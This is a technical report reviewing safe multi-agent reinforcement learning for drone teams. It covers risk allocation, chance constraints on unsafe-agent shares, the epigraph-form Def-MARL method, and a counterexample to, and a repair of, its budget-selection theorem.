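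Suppose the two aircraft share 10 units of risk, each a hundredth of a percent, and the tanker's cost is 16/δ_1 while the other aircraft's is 1/δ_2. At a price of 1 per unit, the tanker chooses 4 units and the other aircraft chooses 1. Half the risk is unused, so the module lowers the price. At 0.25, they choose 8 and 2, which uses up the limit. The total cost is 16/8 + 1/2 = 2.5, compared with 3.4 for an equal split. At this price, a small increase in either aircraft's share of the risk would lower its cost by the same amount, so moving risk from one to the other can't reduce the total.

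Williams and Ono prove that their method finds the same solution as central optimisation, and report that the central module typically uses less than 0.1% of the computing time. The agents must exchange messages with the module while they plan. The equivalence depends on the problem being convex, which rules out obstacles that an agent could pass on either side.

In Ono's account, the method also has no constraints linking the states of two agents, so each agent's risk depends only on its own plan. This restriction matters more for the drones because their risk of colliding with each other depends on both drones' decision rules, as V_i^h does, so neither drone can take on a fixed amount of that risk alone. Ono handles collisions between vehicles with a separate procedure.

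*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) applies the idea to teams that navigate by camera. A central planner divides one risk budget among the agents and changes the shares when an agent can't find a route within its own. "Risk" here is a learned cost that accumulates along each route. The team's risk is defined as the sum of the agents' costs, so dividing the budget wastes none of it, but this sum is not the probability that any agent violates a constraint.

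### Limits on the share of unsafe agents

In some large teams, a few agents may be in a restricted area as long as there aren't too many at once. Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, limit the probability that the share of agents in such an area exceeds a threshold. This is a chance constraint, meaning one that must hold with at least a given probability.

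In one of their simulations, agents cross a grid through three openings in a wall. The probability that more than 30% of them occupy the same opening must not exceed 40% at any step. A standard method for large populations constrains only the average share, and its solution puts that average at exactly 30%, so random variation takes the actual share above 30% nearly half the time. Over 500 trials, the worst violation rate for any opening rose from 38% with 10 agents to 47% with 100.

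Fu and Dubey keep the average below the threshold by a margin that depends on the variance. If the share has standard deviation σ and its average lies d below the threshold, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the threshold by σ²/(σ² + d²). A margin of 1.22σ is enough to limit that probability to 40%. With 20 or more agents, this kept violations to 12% or less and reduced the reward by at most 5%. With 10 agents, the method couldn't find a policy that satisfied its cautious condition, but the policy it returned stayed within the limit in the trials.

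A larger team makes this constraint easier to meet because the share varies less. If 100 agents entered an opening independently, the average share would have to be about 24.7% to leave a margin of 1.22σ below 30%. With 10,000 agents, it could be 29.4%. A rule that no agent may ever fail becomes harder to meet as the team grows, because each added agent could fail. Fu and Dubey's limit applies to each time step separately, so the probability of exceeding the threshold at some point in a run can be higher than at any single step.

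### Safe agents and safe teams in reported results

The safety rate in Zhang and colleagues' simulations is the share of agents that stay safe, not the share of runs in which every agent stays safe. The difference is small for three drones. At a safety rate of 97.9%, all three drones stay safe in between 93.7% and 97.9% of runs, depending on how often drones fail in the same run.

It is much larger in their generalisation test. They trained Def-MARL with 8 agents on TARGET, one of their simulated navigation tasks, and tested the policy on teams of up to 512 agents at the same density. The last two columns estimate the share of fully safe runs under different assumptions. One treats the agents' violations as independent, and the other assumes that every violation is a collision between two agents and that these collisions are independent of each other:

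| Agents | Safety rate | Unsafe agents per run | Fully safe runs, independent agents | Fully safe runs, independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% | 97% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% | 28% |

The safety rate barely falls as the team grows, which is good evidence that each agent avoids violations about as well in a large team as in a small one. But at a safety rate of 99.5%, a team of 512 agents still has an average of 2.6 unsafe agents per run. If their violations were independent, only about 8% of runs would be fully safe. That figure is illustrative, since collisions between agents come in pairs and so are not independent. The safety rate alone is consistent with any share of fully safe runs from 0% to 99.5%.

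Tayal and colleagues report both measures, and their results suggest that violations cluster. With 16 drones, MAD-PINN kept 98.3% of drones safe, and 86% of runs had no collisions. That share would be 76% if violations were independent across drones, and 87% if they occurred in independent pairs. In the same test, Def-MARL, which was trained with 8 drones, kept only 50.9% of drones safe, yet 13% of runs had no collisions. Independent violations would have left fewer than one run in 10,000 free of collisions, and independent pairs only about 0.5% of runs. The true figure for the 512 agents may therefore be well above 8%.

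In the flights with real drones, Zhang and colleagues measure safety per team. In INSPECT, the safety rate is the share of flights in which both drones stay safe. It was 100% for Def-MARL and for the central planner, and 43.75% (7 of 16 flights) for the decentralised planner. Counting per drone could raise the decentralised planner's rate to as much as 71.9%, if only one drone was unsafe in each failed flight. Success in the corridor also requires every drone to stay safe. These results measure team safety directly, but the samples are small. Even after 16 safe flights out of 16, the true failure rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence).

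Measuring team safety directly doesn't require more runs for larger teams. About 300 runs without a violation would show, at the same confidence, that at least 99% of runs are fully safe, whether the team has 3 agents or 512. To guarantee this for 512 agents from individual risks and the union bound, the average per-agent safety rate would have to be at least 99.998%.

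## Training the functions centrally: the epigraph form and Def-MARL

So far the joint policy has been fixed, and the functions V_i^h have only described it. Training has to produce the policy and the functions together, because Def-MARL looks for a joint policy that reaches the goals at low cost and never violates a constraint. The Lagrangian method, the standard tool for constrained problems, tends to fail when the limit on violations is zero.

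### A multiplier that can only grow

The Lagrangian method adds the violations to the cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, and adjusts λ during training. Zhang and colleagues write the every-step constraint as a limit of zero on the total violation. If V^l is the team's total cost, the problem becomes

max_{λ≥0} min_π V^l + λ Σ_k max{h(x^k), 0}.

Training updates the policy to lower this sum and updates λ to raise it. Because the limit on the total violation Σ_k max{h(x^k), 0} is zero, λ changes at a rate proportional to the total violation. This rate is never negative, so λ rises with every violation and never falls. If the limit were d > 0, the rate would be proportional to the total violation minus d, and λ would fall whenever the total violation was below d.

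Drones still collide occasionally during training because they have to try new actions. Suppose one step per run is unsafe on average. With the jump of 0.5 in h_i, that step adds at least 0.5 to the total violation. At a learning rate of 0.003, each update then raises λ by at least 0.0015, or 150 over 100,000 updates. The safety term's effect on the policy is proportional to λ, so it eventually outweighs the cost and makes the updates large and erratic.

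Zhang and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method at this learning rate, the smallest at which it didn't ignore safety, with λ starting at 0.78. Cost and safety fluctuated far more during training than with Def-MARL, and the method performed worst on the three-agent drone tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the total violation with the largest one, V^h, on the TARGET task. At a learning rate of 0.1, the final policy was unsafe. At 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable and the final cost was much higher than Def-MARL's. The multiplier λ kept rising in these tests too. The argument above doesn't fully explain this, because V^h is negative for a safe flight, so λ could have fallen. The paper doesn't discuss why it didn't.

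### The duality gap

Teams face another difficulty when the limits are above zero. Let L(π, λ) be the team's expected reward plus the margin by which it meets each constraint, with each margin multiplied by its own λ. The duality gap is

Δ = min_λ max_π L(π, λ) − max_π min_λ L(π, λ).

The Lagrangian method aims for the first term by finding the best policy for each set of multipliers. The second term is the best reward that any permitted policy can earn, because a large enough multiplier makes the penalty for any violation outweigh the reward. The two terms are equal only if Δ is zero.

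*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a single agent, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that the two values can differ for a team whose members choose their actions independently.

A small example shows why. Two drones each decide whether to enter a corridor or hover, and the team succeeds if exactly one enters. To save battery, each drone may hover at most half the time on average. If they share a coin toss, they can take turns, so the team always succeeds and both drones stay within the limit. If they decide independently, each must enter with probability at least one half, and the team succeeds at most half the time.

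The Lagrangian method adds a penalty for hovering, with a separate weight for each drone. When the penalty weights are equal and moderate, the best independent policy always sends one drone in while the other hovers. The team always succeeds, but the hovering drone breaks its limit. If training raises that drone's weight, the two swap roles and the other drone breaks its limit. The first term in the gap is therefore 100%, the second is 50%, and Δ is one half.

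In Chen, Huang and Zhou's example, the gap is 3/4. Their bound on the remaining violations has one term that shrinks with more training and another, 2Δ, that doesn't. They also construct a case in which the Lagrangian method never produces a permitted policy, while an alternative that switches directly between improving reward and improving safety finds the best one. In another case, the outcome is reversed.

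The gap can't explain the trouble when the limit is zero, at least if every drone sees the joint state and there are finitely many states and actions. If a random policy never causes a violation, neither do the fixed policies it mixes, and the best of those is at least as good as the mixture, so the drones don't need a shared coin. Any sufficiently large λ makes the best safe policy optimal, so the gap is zero, but training with such a λ is difficult.

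### Turning the cost into a budget

The epigraph form avoids the multiplier. (The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph.) For a given starting state, the derivation has four steps:

1. The original problem is to minimise V^l over π, subject to V^h ≤ 0.
2. Introduce a cost budget z that the cost may not exceed. The problem is now to minimise z over π and z, subject to V^h ≤ 0 and V^l ≤ z. At the solution, z equals the lowest safe cost, because any slack would allow a smaller z.
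3. Replace the two constraints with a single one on their maximum, as for the joint safe set: max{V^h, V^l − z} ≤ 0.
4. For a given z, some policy satisfies this constraint exactly when the policy with the smallest left-hand side does. The search over policies can therefore move inside the constraint:

minimise z, subject to min_π max{V^h, V^l − z} ≤ 0.

The inner problem, the search over π for a fixed z, has no constraints, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it. The outer problem is a search over a single number.

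Suppose a team has four policies for the corridor. Rushing in costs 0.10 but has V^h = +0.05. Taking turns with a small gap costs 0.20 and has V^h = −0.02. Taking turns with a wide gap costs 0.30 and has V^h = −0.06, and staying put costs 0.60 and has V^h = −0.10. The table gives max{V^h, V^l − z} for each policy:

| Budget z | Rush | Small gap | Wide gap | Stay put | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
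| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Rush |
| 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.42 | Small gap |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Small gap |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.20 | Wide gap |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.10 | Stay put |

The smallest budget with a best value at or below zero is 0.20, which is the lowest cost of any safe policy. No policy is both safe and within a smaller budget. With a larger budget, the team uses the excess to keep a wider safety margin.

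Cost and violation have different units, so the choice of units affects which policy a given budget selects. For example, if the costs were twice as high, a budget of 0.40 would select the small gap. But the smallest workable budget would still be the cost of the lowest-cost safe policy, because whether a budget is workable depends only on the signs of the violation and of the cost minus the budget.

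Training on this objective is steadier because z is subtracted from the cost and doesn't multiply anything, so the size of an update doesn't depend on z. An update reduces the violation when V^h is the larger term and reduces the cost otherwise.

### A total value for each agent

The max-decomposition carries over to the new objective:

max{V^h, V^l − z} = max{max_i V_i^h, V^l − z} = max_i max{V_i^h, V^l − z}.

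The last step works because repeating a number inside a maximum doesn't change the maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the inner maximum, V_i = max{V_i^h, V^l − z}, the agent's total value. It combines the agent's own worst violation with the whole team's cost, so only the constraint is split between the agents.

For example, suppose V^l − z is −0.04, V_A^h is −0.02 and V_B^h is −0.06. Drone A's total value is −0.02, which comes from its safety term V_A^h, so A's training widens its safety margin. Drone B's total value is −0.04, which comes from the cost term V^l − z, so B's training helps the team reach its goals.

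As with V_i^h, learning V from simulated flights requires a recursion. The violation part is a maximum over time and the cost part is a sum, so the budget has to shrink as the team spends it:

V(x^k, z^k; π) = max{h(x^k), V(x^{k+1}, z^{k+1}; π)}, where z^{k+1} = z^k − l(x^k, π(x^k)).

To prove this, start from the definition, with l^p for the cost at step p:

V(x^k, z^k; π) = max{max_{p≥k} h(x^p), Σ_{p≥k} l^p − z^k}

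= max{h(x^k), max_{p≥k+1} h(x^p), Σ_{p≥k+1} l^p − (z^k − l^k)}

= max{h(x^k), V(x^{k+1}, z^{k+1}; π)}.

The second line takes the present violation out of the maximum and moves the present cost from the sum to the budget. The last two terms in that line then match the definition of V one step later, with a budget of z^k − l^k. If a team with a budget of 0.20 incurs a cost of 0.01 on the first step, it faces the same problem from the next state with a budget of 0.19.

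The joint state and the remaining budget z therefore contain everything that matters about the past. A decision rule that takes z as an additional input doesn't need to know how much the team has already spent or where.

### One round of training

Def-MARL trains three neural networks. The first is the decision rule π(o_i, z), and the second is the constraint-value network V^h(o_i, z). All the agents share these two networks, but each agent supplies its own observation. The third network, V^l(x, z), predicts the team cost from the joint state. In each round, the training program does the following:

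1. It draws random starting states and, for each one, a random budget between −0.5 and an upper limit z_max.
2. It simulates the flights in 128 copies of the environment with the current decision rule. After each step, it subtracts the team's cost from the budget.
3. It runs the two value networks on the recorded states and observations to get predictions of cost and violation.
4. For each agent, it combines these predictions into the total value max{V^h(o_i, z), V^l(x, z) − z}. From this it computes the advantage of each action, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than the networks had predicted. It uses generalised advantage estimation for this.
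5. It adjusts the two value networks to reduce the squared error between their predictions and the targets from the simulated flights.
6. It makes actions with a good advantage more likely, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO keeps each update small by removing the incentive to change the probability of any action by more than a set amount, here 25%.

The networks take a graph of the scene as input. Every drone, goal and obstacle is a node, and each drone is linked to anything within its range. Each link carries the relative position and velocity. A drone's node collects a weighted sum of its neighbours' information, with learned weights. The decision rule and the constraint-value network use only that drone's node, while the cost network averages the nodes of the whole team. Since a graph can have any number of nodes, the same trained network works for teams of different sizes.

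The table sets out where each part gets its information and what happens to it after training:

| Part | Input | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule π | Local observation and z | Each drone keeps it |
| Constraint-value network V^h | Local observation and z | Each drone keeps it |
| Cost network V^l | Joint state and z | Engineers discard it |
| Running budget | Cost of the whole team | Each drone chooses its own z instead |

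The cost network has to be central because a drone can't tell from its own surroundings whether a distant teammate has reached its goal. The constraint-value network takes local input but is also trained centrally. Its targets come from simulations of the whole team and change whenever the shared decision rule changes.

PPO also relies on some randomness in the actions, so the same state can lead to different flights even though the simulated dynamics are deterministic. The constraint-value network therefore learns an average violation over these flights, which has the weaknesses of averages described earlier.

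The update in step 6 also simplifies the inner problem. In that problem, the team minimises the largest V_i, but the update computes each drone's advantage from its own V_i alone. If B cuts in front of A and A swerves into a wall, A's total value becomes positive, but B's changes only if the team cost changes, so the update may not discourage B from cutting in front of A again. Collisions between drones don't have this problem because they raise both drones' values.

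### Choosing the range of budgets

The upper limit z_max must be high enough to include the budgets the drones will need. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a worst-case run in which every agent starts as far as possible from its goal, never gets closer and uses full acceleration throughout. In their larger arena, this estimate is almost 3 if a goal can be a full diagonal away. Def-MARL's costs on the four tasks in that arena were between 0.12 and 0.20, so most training flights have far more budget than they need.

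On SPREAD, a task in which three drones cover three unassigned goals, halving z_max or raising it by half made little difference. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%, because some situations needed budgets that were not used in training. Doubling it kept the safety rate at 99.0% but raised the cost from 0.162 to 0.228. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to having too few training flights with budgets near the right one.

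### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight tasks. In six, drones have to reach assigned goals (TARGET), cover unassigned ones (SPREAD, CORRIDOR and CONNECTSPREAD) or spread out evenly on a circle or a line (FORMATION and LINE). The other two use simulated running robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, which have to run as fast as possible without hitting a wall that moves ahead of them. In one, two agents each control three joints of a single robot. In the other, four agents control two linked robots. The single-robot task provides little evidence about the max-decomposition, since both agents are parts of one body and any collision involves both.

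Def-MARL was compared with two kinds of method, both using the same type of graph network. One, based on an existing method called InforMARL, adds a fixed penalty for violations to the cost, with a weight of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. The other, MAPPO-Lagrangian, combines a multi-agent version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier λ that starts at 1 or 5. The published learning rate for λ is 0.0000001, so 100,000 updates with a total violation of 0.5 at each would raise it by 0.005. In practice, this is another fixed penalty. The evidence for an unstable multiplier comes from the versions with higher learning rates.

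Each method had three training runs with 32 starting positions each. Competing methods with light penalties achieved low costs but often violated constraints, while those with heavy penalties were safe but had much higher costs. The best competing method varied from task to task. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious methods on every task, at a cost close to that of the least cautious.

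Even so, 1% to 2.1% of Def-MARL's agents violated a constraint in the drone tasks, although the method is meant to prevent all violations.

In the corridor, the drones covered all three goals with Def-MARL. With the other methods, light penalties left one drone behind, and heavy penalties kept the drones safe but led them to ignore the goals. Zhang and colleagues explain that the penalty changes the problem, so even perfect training might not find the solution to the original one. This is true of a light penalty, which can make a few collisions worthwhile. But a heavy penalty can't make a safe solution worse, because a team without violations receives no penalty. The drones probably ignored the goals because random actions during training cause many collisions in a narrow corridor, which makes every attempt to enter seem to bring large penalties.

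Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for Def-MARL on all tasks, whereas the other methods needed a different penalty for each task. This advantage is partial, because the budget range and the length of training still varied between tasks, and for the running robots they first had to train policies without constraints to find a suitable z_max.

Def-MARL also performed best with 5 and 7 agents on FORMATION and LINE, and with 8, 12 and 16 on TARGET, where GPU memory limited the number of agents. On the simplest tasks with three agents, training Def-MARL took about six hours on one GPU, the same as the Lagrangian method took and an hour longer than training with a fixed penalty.

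### Flights with real drones

The experiments with real drones compared Def-MARL with model predictive control rather than with other learning methods. They used Crazyflies, small quadcopters, in the corridor and in INSPECT, where the target flies a figure of eight among obstacles. The two drones watching it have to stay out of a zone around it, so neither can simply follow it closely. Each method flew from 16 starting positions per task:

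| Method | Corridor: successful flights | INSPECT: steps without a view of the target | INSPECT: safe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 85.5 ± 42.9 | 100% |
| Central predictive control | 0% (87.5% with assigned goals) | 206 ± 53.2 | 100% |
| Decentralised predictive control | 62.5% (with assigned goals) | 251 ± 59.1 | 43.75% |

Def-MARL's drones learned to go through the corridor one at a time. In INSPECT, they waited on different sides of the obstacles and took turns watching the target. They still lost sight of it for a while, partly because neither drone could see it at the start of some flights.

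The central planner in INSPECT sent the nearer drone after the target and left the other where it was. The cost function helps to explain this. When neither drone can see the target, the cost depends only on the drone closest to regaining a view, so an optimiser that improves its plan in small steps can't reduce the cost by moving the other one. The corridor cost has the same feature, since it counts only the drone nearest each goal. Reinforcement learning tries many whole flights, so it can find that moving the second drone lowers the cost later. Under decentralised control, both drones chased the target and sometimes came too close to each other.

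Seven drones then flew the same corridor from nine starting positions, and all nine flights succeeded. This test was harder than the one with three drones because more drones had to share the same space.

A laptop ran the decision rules for all the drones and gave each rule only its own drone's local information. A positioning system with fixed base stations tracked the drones, and their onboard controllers followed the laptop's commands. The flights therefore show that the rules can work under real flight dynamics using local information, but the flights didn't test onboard sensing or direct radio links between drones.

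Zhang and colleagues state that the theoretical safety guarantee requires the optimal value function and policy, which training only approximates. Their convergence result for the inner problem guarantees only a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change can improve. Such a policy may be unsafe even if a safe one exists. They also note that their model leaves out noise, disturbances and delays, and that the optimality result may fail if the drones don't agree on a budget.

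### Computing the budget during training

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the epigraph form to agents that act at irregular intervals. This later method no longer searches for a budget during execution. In continuous time, the best achievable cost satisfies a differential equation, and the network learns partly by reducing its errors in that equation. A hard constraint makes this difficult because the value jumps at the border between states that can be kept safe and those that can't, but the total value max{V^h, V^l − z} is continuous there.

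Def-MARL draws its training budgets at random. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the best budget for each state from two central networks, one that predicts cost and one that predicts the largest future violation. If the predicted violation is zero or below, the smallest workable budget is the predicted cost. If it is above zero, no budget works, and they use the upper limit.

With their formulas, training reduces the violation if the forecast is positive and reduces the cost if it isn't. Wang and colleagues' record of one training run fits this description. After 1,000 episodes, the budget stayed at its upper limit because the agents kept entering states with a positive forecast. By episode 23,000, the forecasts stayed at or below zero, and the budget fell steadily during each rollout.

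The finished decision rule doesn't take z as an input, so the agents don't have to search for it in flight. But the constraint network needs the joint state, so the agents can't run it onboard. They therefore can't forecast their own violations, and a designer can't make them more cautious by requiring a larger predicted margin.

Wang and colleagues used eight random seeds, 30,000 training episodes and 100 test episodes. Most of the particle tasks had two or three agents, and the robot tasks had up to eight. They compared their method with trust-region and Lagrangian methods, a barrier-function method and their own adaptation of Def-MARL's scheme. Their method had nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every scenario. The violation rate is the share of episodes with any violation, which is a stricter measure than the share of safe agents.

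They attribute the weaker results of the adapted Def-MARL scheme to random budgets, which send the decision rule conflicting signals. This doesn't contradict the stable training that Zhang and colleagues report, because the adaptation must also satisfy a differential equation and acts at irregular times. In other tests, budgets below the calculated one led to many more violations and only slightly lower costs, while budgets above it had the opposite effect. Small random disturbances made little difference, but larger ones led to unstable and sometimes failed policies.

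Wang and colleagues define the largest violation without a discount, but their recursion multiplies the whole future value by a discount factor, and their convergence proof uses the recursion of Fisac and colleagues. These three versions can give different values for the same flight, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.5. The proof therefore doesn't establish that training finds the function they define.

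### A constraint that belongs to the whole team

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the epigraph form for a different purpose. Its method, EFXplorer, rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states so that they discover new ways to cooperate. The constraint is that the team must do its task at least as well as it did under a reference policy, such as the previous version of its policy.

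Each agent has an exploration budget, which is a target for how much novelty it finds. At every step, the method compares the predicted effect of the joint action on the team's reward with the agent's expected novelty beyond its budget, and training increases whichever is smaller. The method uses a minimum where Def-MARL uses a maximum because both quantities should be high. An agent therefore gets no credit for exploration that would harm the team's task.

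Son and colleagues say they could not use Def-MARL as a baseline because it defines a separate constraint function for each agent, whereas their constraint concerns the whole team's reward. They instead compared EFXplorer with a team version of an earlier single-agent epigraph method, which passes the worst value backwards through time as V^h does. This version made no progress at any setting they tried when four agents had to push a heavy package together. When four agents had to balance a package on a rod, it did no better than ordinary training without exploration rewards.

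Their explanation is that the backward recursion treats every temporary drop in the team's prospects as a violation. That would be right for a crash, which nothing later can undo. But a team's reward adds up over time, so a later gain can make up for an early loss. Def-MARL's split needs a constraint that is a maximum over both agents and time, and this constraint is therefore neither. The one quantity of the same kind in Def-MARL is the team cost, which a central network predicts without splitting it.

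## Agreeing on a cost budget at run time

Def-MARL's decision rule takes a cost budget z as an input, so each drone needs a value for z before it can act. In flight, z should be the smallest budget that keeps the team safe.

A single agent can find this budget with a simple search. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) presents the single-agent method that Def-MARL extends. The method searches on the total value, min_π max{V^h, V^l − z}. For any given policy, raising z never raises max{V^h, V^l − z}, so it never raises the minimum over policies. The total value therefore crosses zero at most once, and bisection finds the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The method runs this search in advance for many sampled states and trains another network to predict the result, so the agent doesn't have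 to search while it operates.

The total value includes the whole team's future cost, which the drones can't predict in flight. Def-MARL therefore needs a way to find the budget from the functions V_i^h alone.

### Theorem 1

Let π_z be the joint policy that the inner problem selects when every drone uses the same budget z. Zhang and colleagues assume that no two budgets lead to the same cost. Under this assumption, their Theorem 1 states that the outer problem is equivalent to

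z_i = min{z : V_i^h(o_i; π_z) ≤ 0} for each drone i,

z = max_i z_i.

Each drone computes the smallest budget predicted to keep it within its own limits, and the team adopts the largest of these budgets. If three drones compute 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, they all use 0.20. The theorem on Zhang and colleagues' project page has the same form, except that its V_i^h takes the joint state as input, which a drone doesn't have in flight.

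At every time step, the drones do the following:

1. Each drone runs its constraint-value network with different budgets until it finds the smallest one for which the forecast is at or below −ξ, the safety margin of −0.4.
2. If the designer has switched on communication, connected drones exchange their budgets and adopt the largest.
3. Each drone feeds its observation and the budget into the decision rule and applies the resulting acceleration.

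Because the drones search again at every step, they don't have to track how much of its cost budget the team has used. In the ideal case, the lowest-cost safe way to continue from the next state is to keep the current policy, so the new search selects it again.

Wang and colleagues object that searching at every step takes a lot of computation and is often too slow for real-time control, which is one reason they moved the search into training. The computation seems manageable for small teams. In Zhang and colleagues' flights, one laptop did these calculations for up to seven drones, 50 times per second. The network's design helps because z enters only after the drones' information has passed through the graph, so a drone has to repeat only the small final layers to test another budget.

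### How the proof works

The original outer problem requires both V^h ≤ 0 and V^l ≤ z, but the drones check only their own parts of V^h. Lemma 1 justifies leaving out the cost condition. By the lemma, if z* is the smallest budget for which V^h(π_z) ≤ 0, then π_{z*} has the lowest cost of any safe policy.

In the corridor example from the section on training, rushing in costs 0.10 and violates the constraint by 0.05, while taking turns with a small gap is safe and costs 0.20. Once the budget exceeds 0.15, the small gap is over budget by less than 0.05, so solving the inner problem selects it over rushing. A search that checks only safety therefore stops at a budget of about 0.15 instead of 0.20, but it selects the same policy. The budget in Theorem 1 therefore selects the right policy, though that policy's cost may exceed the budget.

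The proof of Lemma 1 is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that some safe policy π̃ has a lower cost than π_{z*}. The main step, Lemma 2, uses the budget z† = V^l(π̃) − V^h(π̃). At this budget, π̃ overspends by exactly V^h(π̃), so the two terms in its maximum are equal. The policy that the inner problem selects at z† has a maximum no larger than this, so neither its violation nor its cost exceeds that of π̃. This leaves two cases. In the first, the cost of π_{z*} is no higher than that of the policy selected at z†, which contradicts the assumption. In the second, z† is smaller than z*, which contradicts the choice of z* as the smallest safe budget.

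Lemma 3 states that V^h is no higher at budgets above z* than at z* itself. The underlying argument works for any two budgets z < z′. Suppose they select π and π′, and π′ has the higher violation:

1. At z′, the inner problem prefers π′ despite its higher violation. The cost term must therefore decide the comparison, so π′ costs no more than π, and π is over budget by at least V^h(π′).
2. At the smaller budget z, π is even further over budget, but the inner problem prefers it to π′. Therefore π costs no more than π′.
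3. The two policies have the same cost, which the assumption rules out.

Without the assumption, a tie between policies can make the violation rise with the budget. Suppose two policies both cost 0.20, but one has a violation of −0.05 and the other +0.01. At budgets of 0.10 and 0.15, the cost term is the larger one for both policies, so they tie. Training could then settle on the safe policy at 0.10 and the unsafe one at 0.15. The assumption is stricter than necessary because it also rules out two budgets selecting the same policy, which is harmless. The proof only needs policies with equal costs to have equal violations.

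Zhang and colleagues prove Theorem 1 by showing that max_i z_i can be neither larger nor smaller than z*. It can't be larger because every drone is safe at z*, and z_i is the smallest budget at which drone i is safe. It can't be smaller because max_i z_i is at least as large as each z_i, so by Lemma 3 every drone, and therefore the whole team, is safe at max_i z_i.

This last step has a gap. Lemma 3 is about the joint violation V^h, but the proof applies it to each drone's V_i^h, starting from z_i. A larger budget can't raise the largest violation in the team, but it can raise one drone's violation while lowering another's.

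### A counterexample

The following counterexample is original to this report. Two drones have a job that takes one of them close to a wall. The cheapest policies send drone 2, and the others send drone 1. The more the team spends, the more slowly and carefully that drone flies. The available policies have costs s from 0 to 10, and the joint violation is 5 − s, in some convenient unit. The drones' own violations are:

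- for s below 2, V_1^h = −1 and V_2^h = 5 − s
- for s of 2 or more, V_1^h = 5 − s and V_2^h = min(−1, 5 − s).

In both cases, the larger of the two values is 5 − s, as the max-decomposition requires.

For a budget z, the inner problem minimises max{5 − s, s − z}. The first term falls as s rises and the second term grows, so the minimum is where they are equal, at s = (5 + z)/2. Budgets from −5 to 15 cover all the policies. Each budget leads to a different cost, so the theorem's assumption holds. (Negative budgets are allowed, and Def-MARL's own training range starts at −0.5. Adding 5 to every cost would make all these budgets non-negative and change nothing else.)

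| Budget z | Cost s | V_1^h | V_2^h | Joint violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| −3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Drone 1 is safe at the lowest budget, so z_1 = −5. Drone 2 is first safe at −1, so z_2 = −1. The team adopts the larger value, −1, according to the formula in Theorem 1. But at that budget drone 1 takes over the dangerous job and violates its constraint by 3. The smallest budget that is safe for both drones is 5.

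The joint violation falls steadily down the table, as Lemma 3 requires, but drone 1's violation jumps from −1 to 3 partway down, and z_1 comes from the rows before the jump. The safety margin ξ doesn't help, since both drones' forecasts are well below −0.4 at the budgets they choose.

The formula can fail even without a jump. Suppose V_1^h rises steadily from −1 at s = 1 to 3 at s = 2, while V_2^h falls steadily from 3 at s = 2 to −1 at s = 3. The formula then gives a budget of 0.5, at which drone 1 violates its constraint by 2.25.

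The formula gives the right budget exactly when the same drone is unsafe at every budget below z*, because that drone's z_i is then z*. Two drones whose only risk is hitting each other always meet this condition, since they have the same violation. With three drones, the condition can fail. Suppose the budgets below z* are split into three ranges, and drones 1 and 2 collide in the lowest range, 2 and 3 in the middle one, and 1 and 3 in the highest. Each drone is then safe at some budget below z*, so every z_i is too small. Zhang and colleagues don't report how each drone's forecast varies with z, so it is unclear how often this happens in their tasks.

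### Repairing the theorem

Equality returns if each drone looks for the point from which it stays safe, instead of the first point at which it is safe. Let

Z_i = min{z : V_i^h(π_{z′}) ≤ 0 for every z′ ≥ z}.

Then max_i Z_i = z*. At the budget max_i Z_i, every drone is safe, so the team is safe and z* can't be larger. Conversely, Lemma 3 shows that the team is safe at z* and every larger budget. Each drone is therefore safe at those budgets, so no Z_i can be larger than z*. In the counterexample, Z_1 = 5 and Z_2 = −1, so the maximum is 5, which is the correct value.

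The repair requires the drones to search differently. Zhang and colleagues use Chandrupatla's method, which combines bisection with interpolation to find a change of sign between two budgets. In the counterexample, drone 1 is safe at both ends of the range, so there is no change of sign to find. A drone could instead start at the largest budget and work down in small steps until it forecasts that a budget is unsafe. With steps of 0.01, a range from −0.5 to 3 takes about 350 forecasts, which a small network can compute as one batch. This search could still miss an unsafe range narrower than a step, and a single false alarm near the top of the range would raise the budget unnecessarily.

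### Passing on the largest budget

Once each drone has its own budget, the team needs the maximum. The drones can find it without a central computer by using max-consensus. In each round, every drone sends its current value to its neighbours and keeps the largest of its own value and those it receives. Suppose drones A, B and C form a chain with budgets of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30. After one round they hold 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30, and after two rounds they all hold 0.30.

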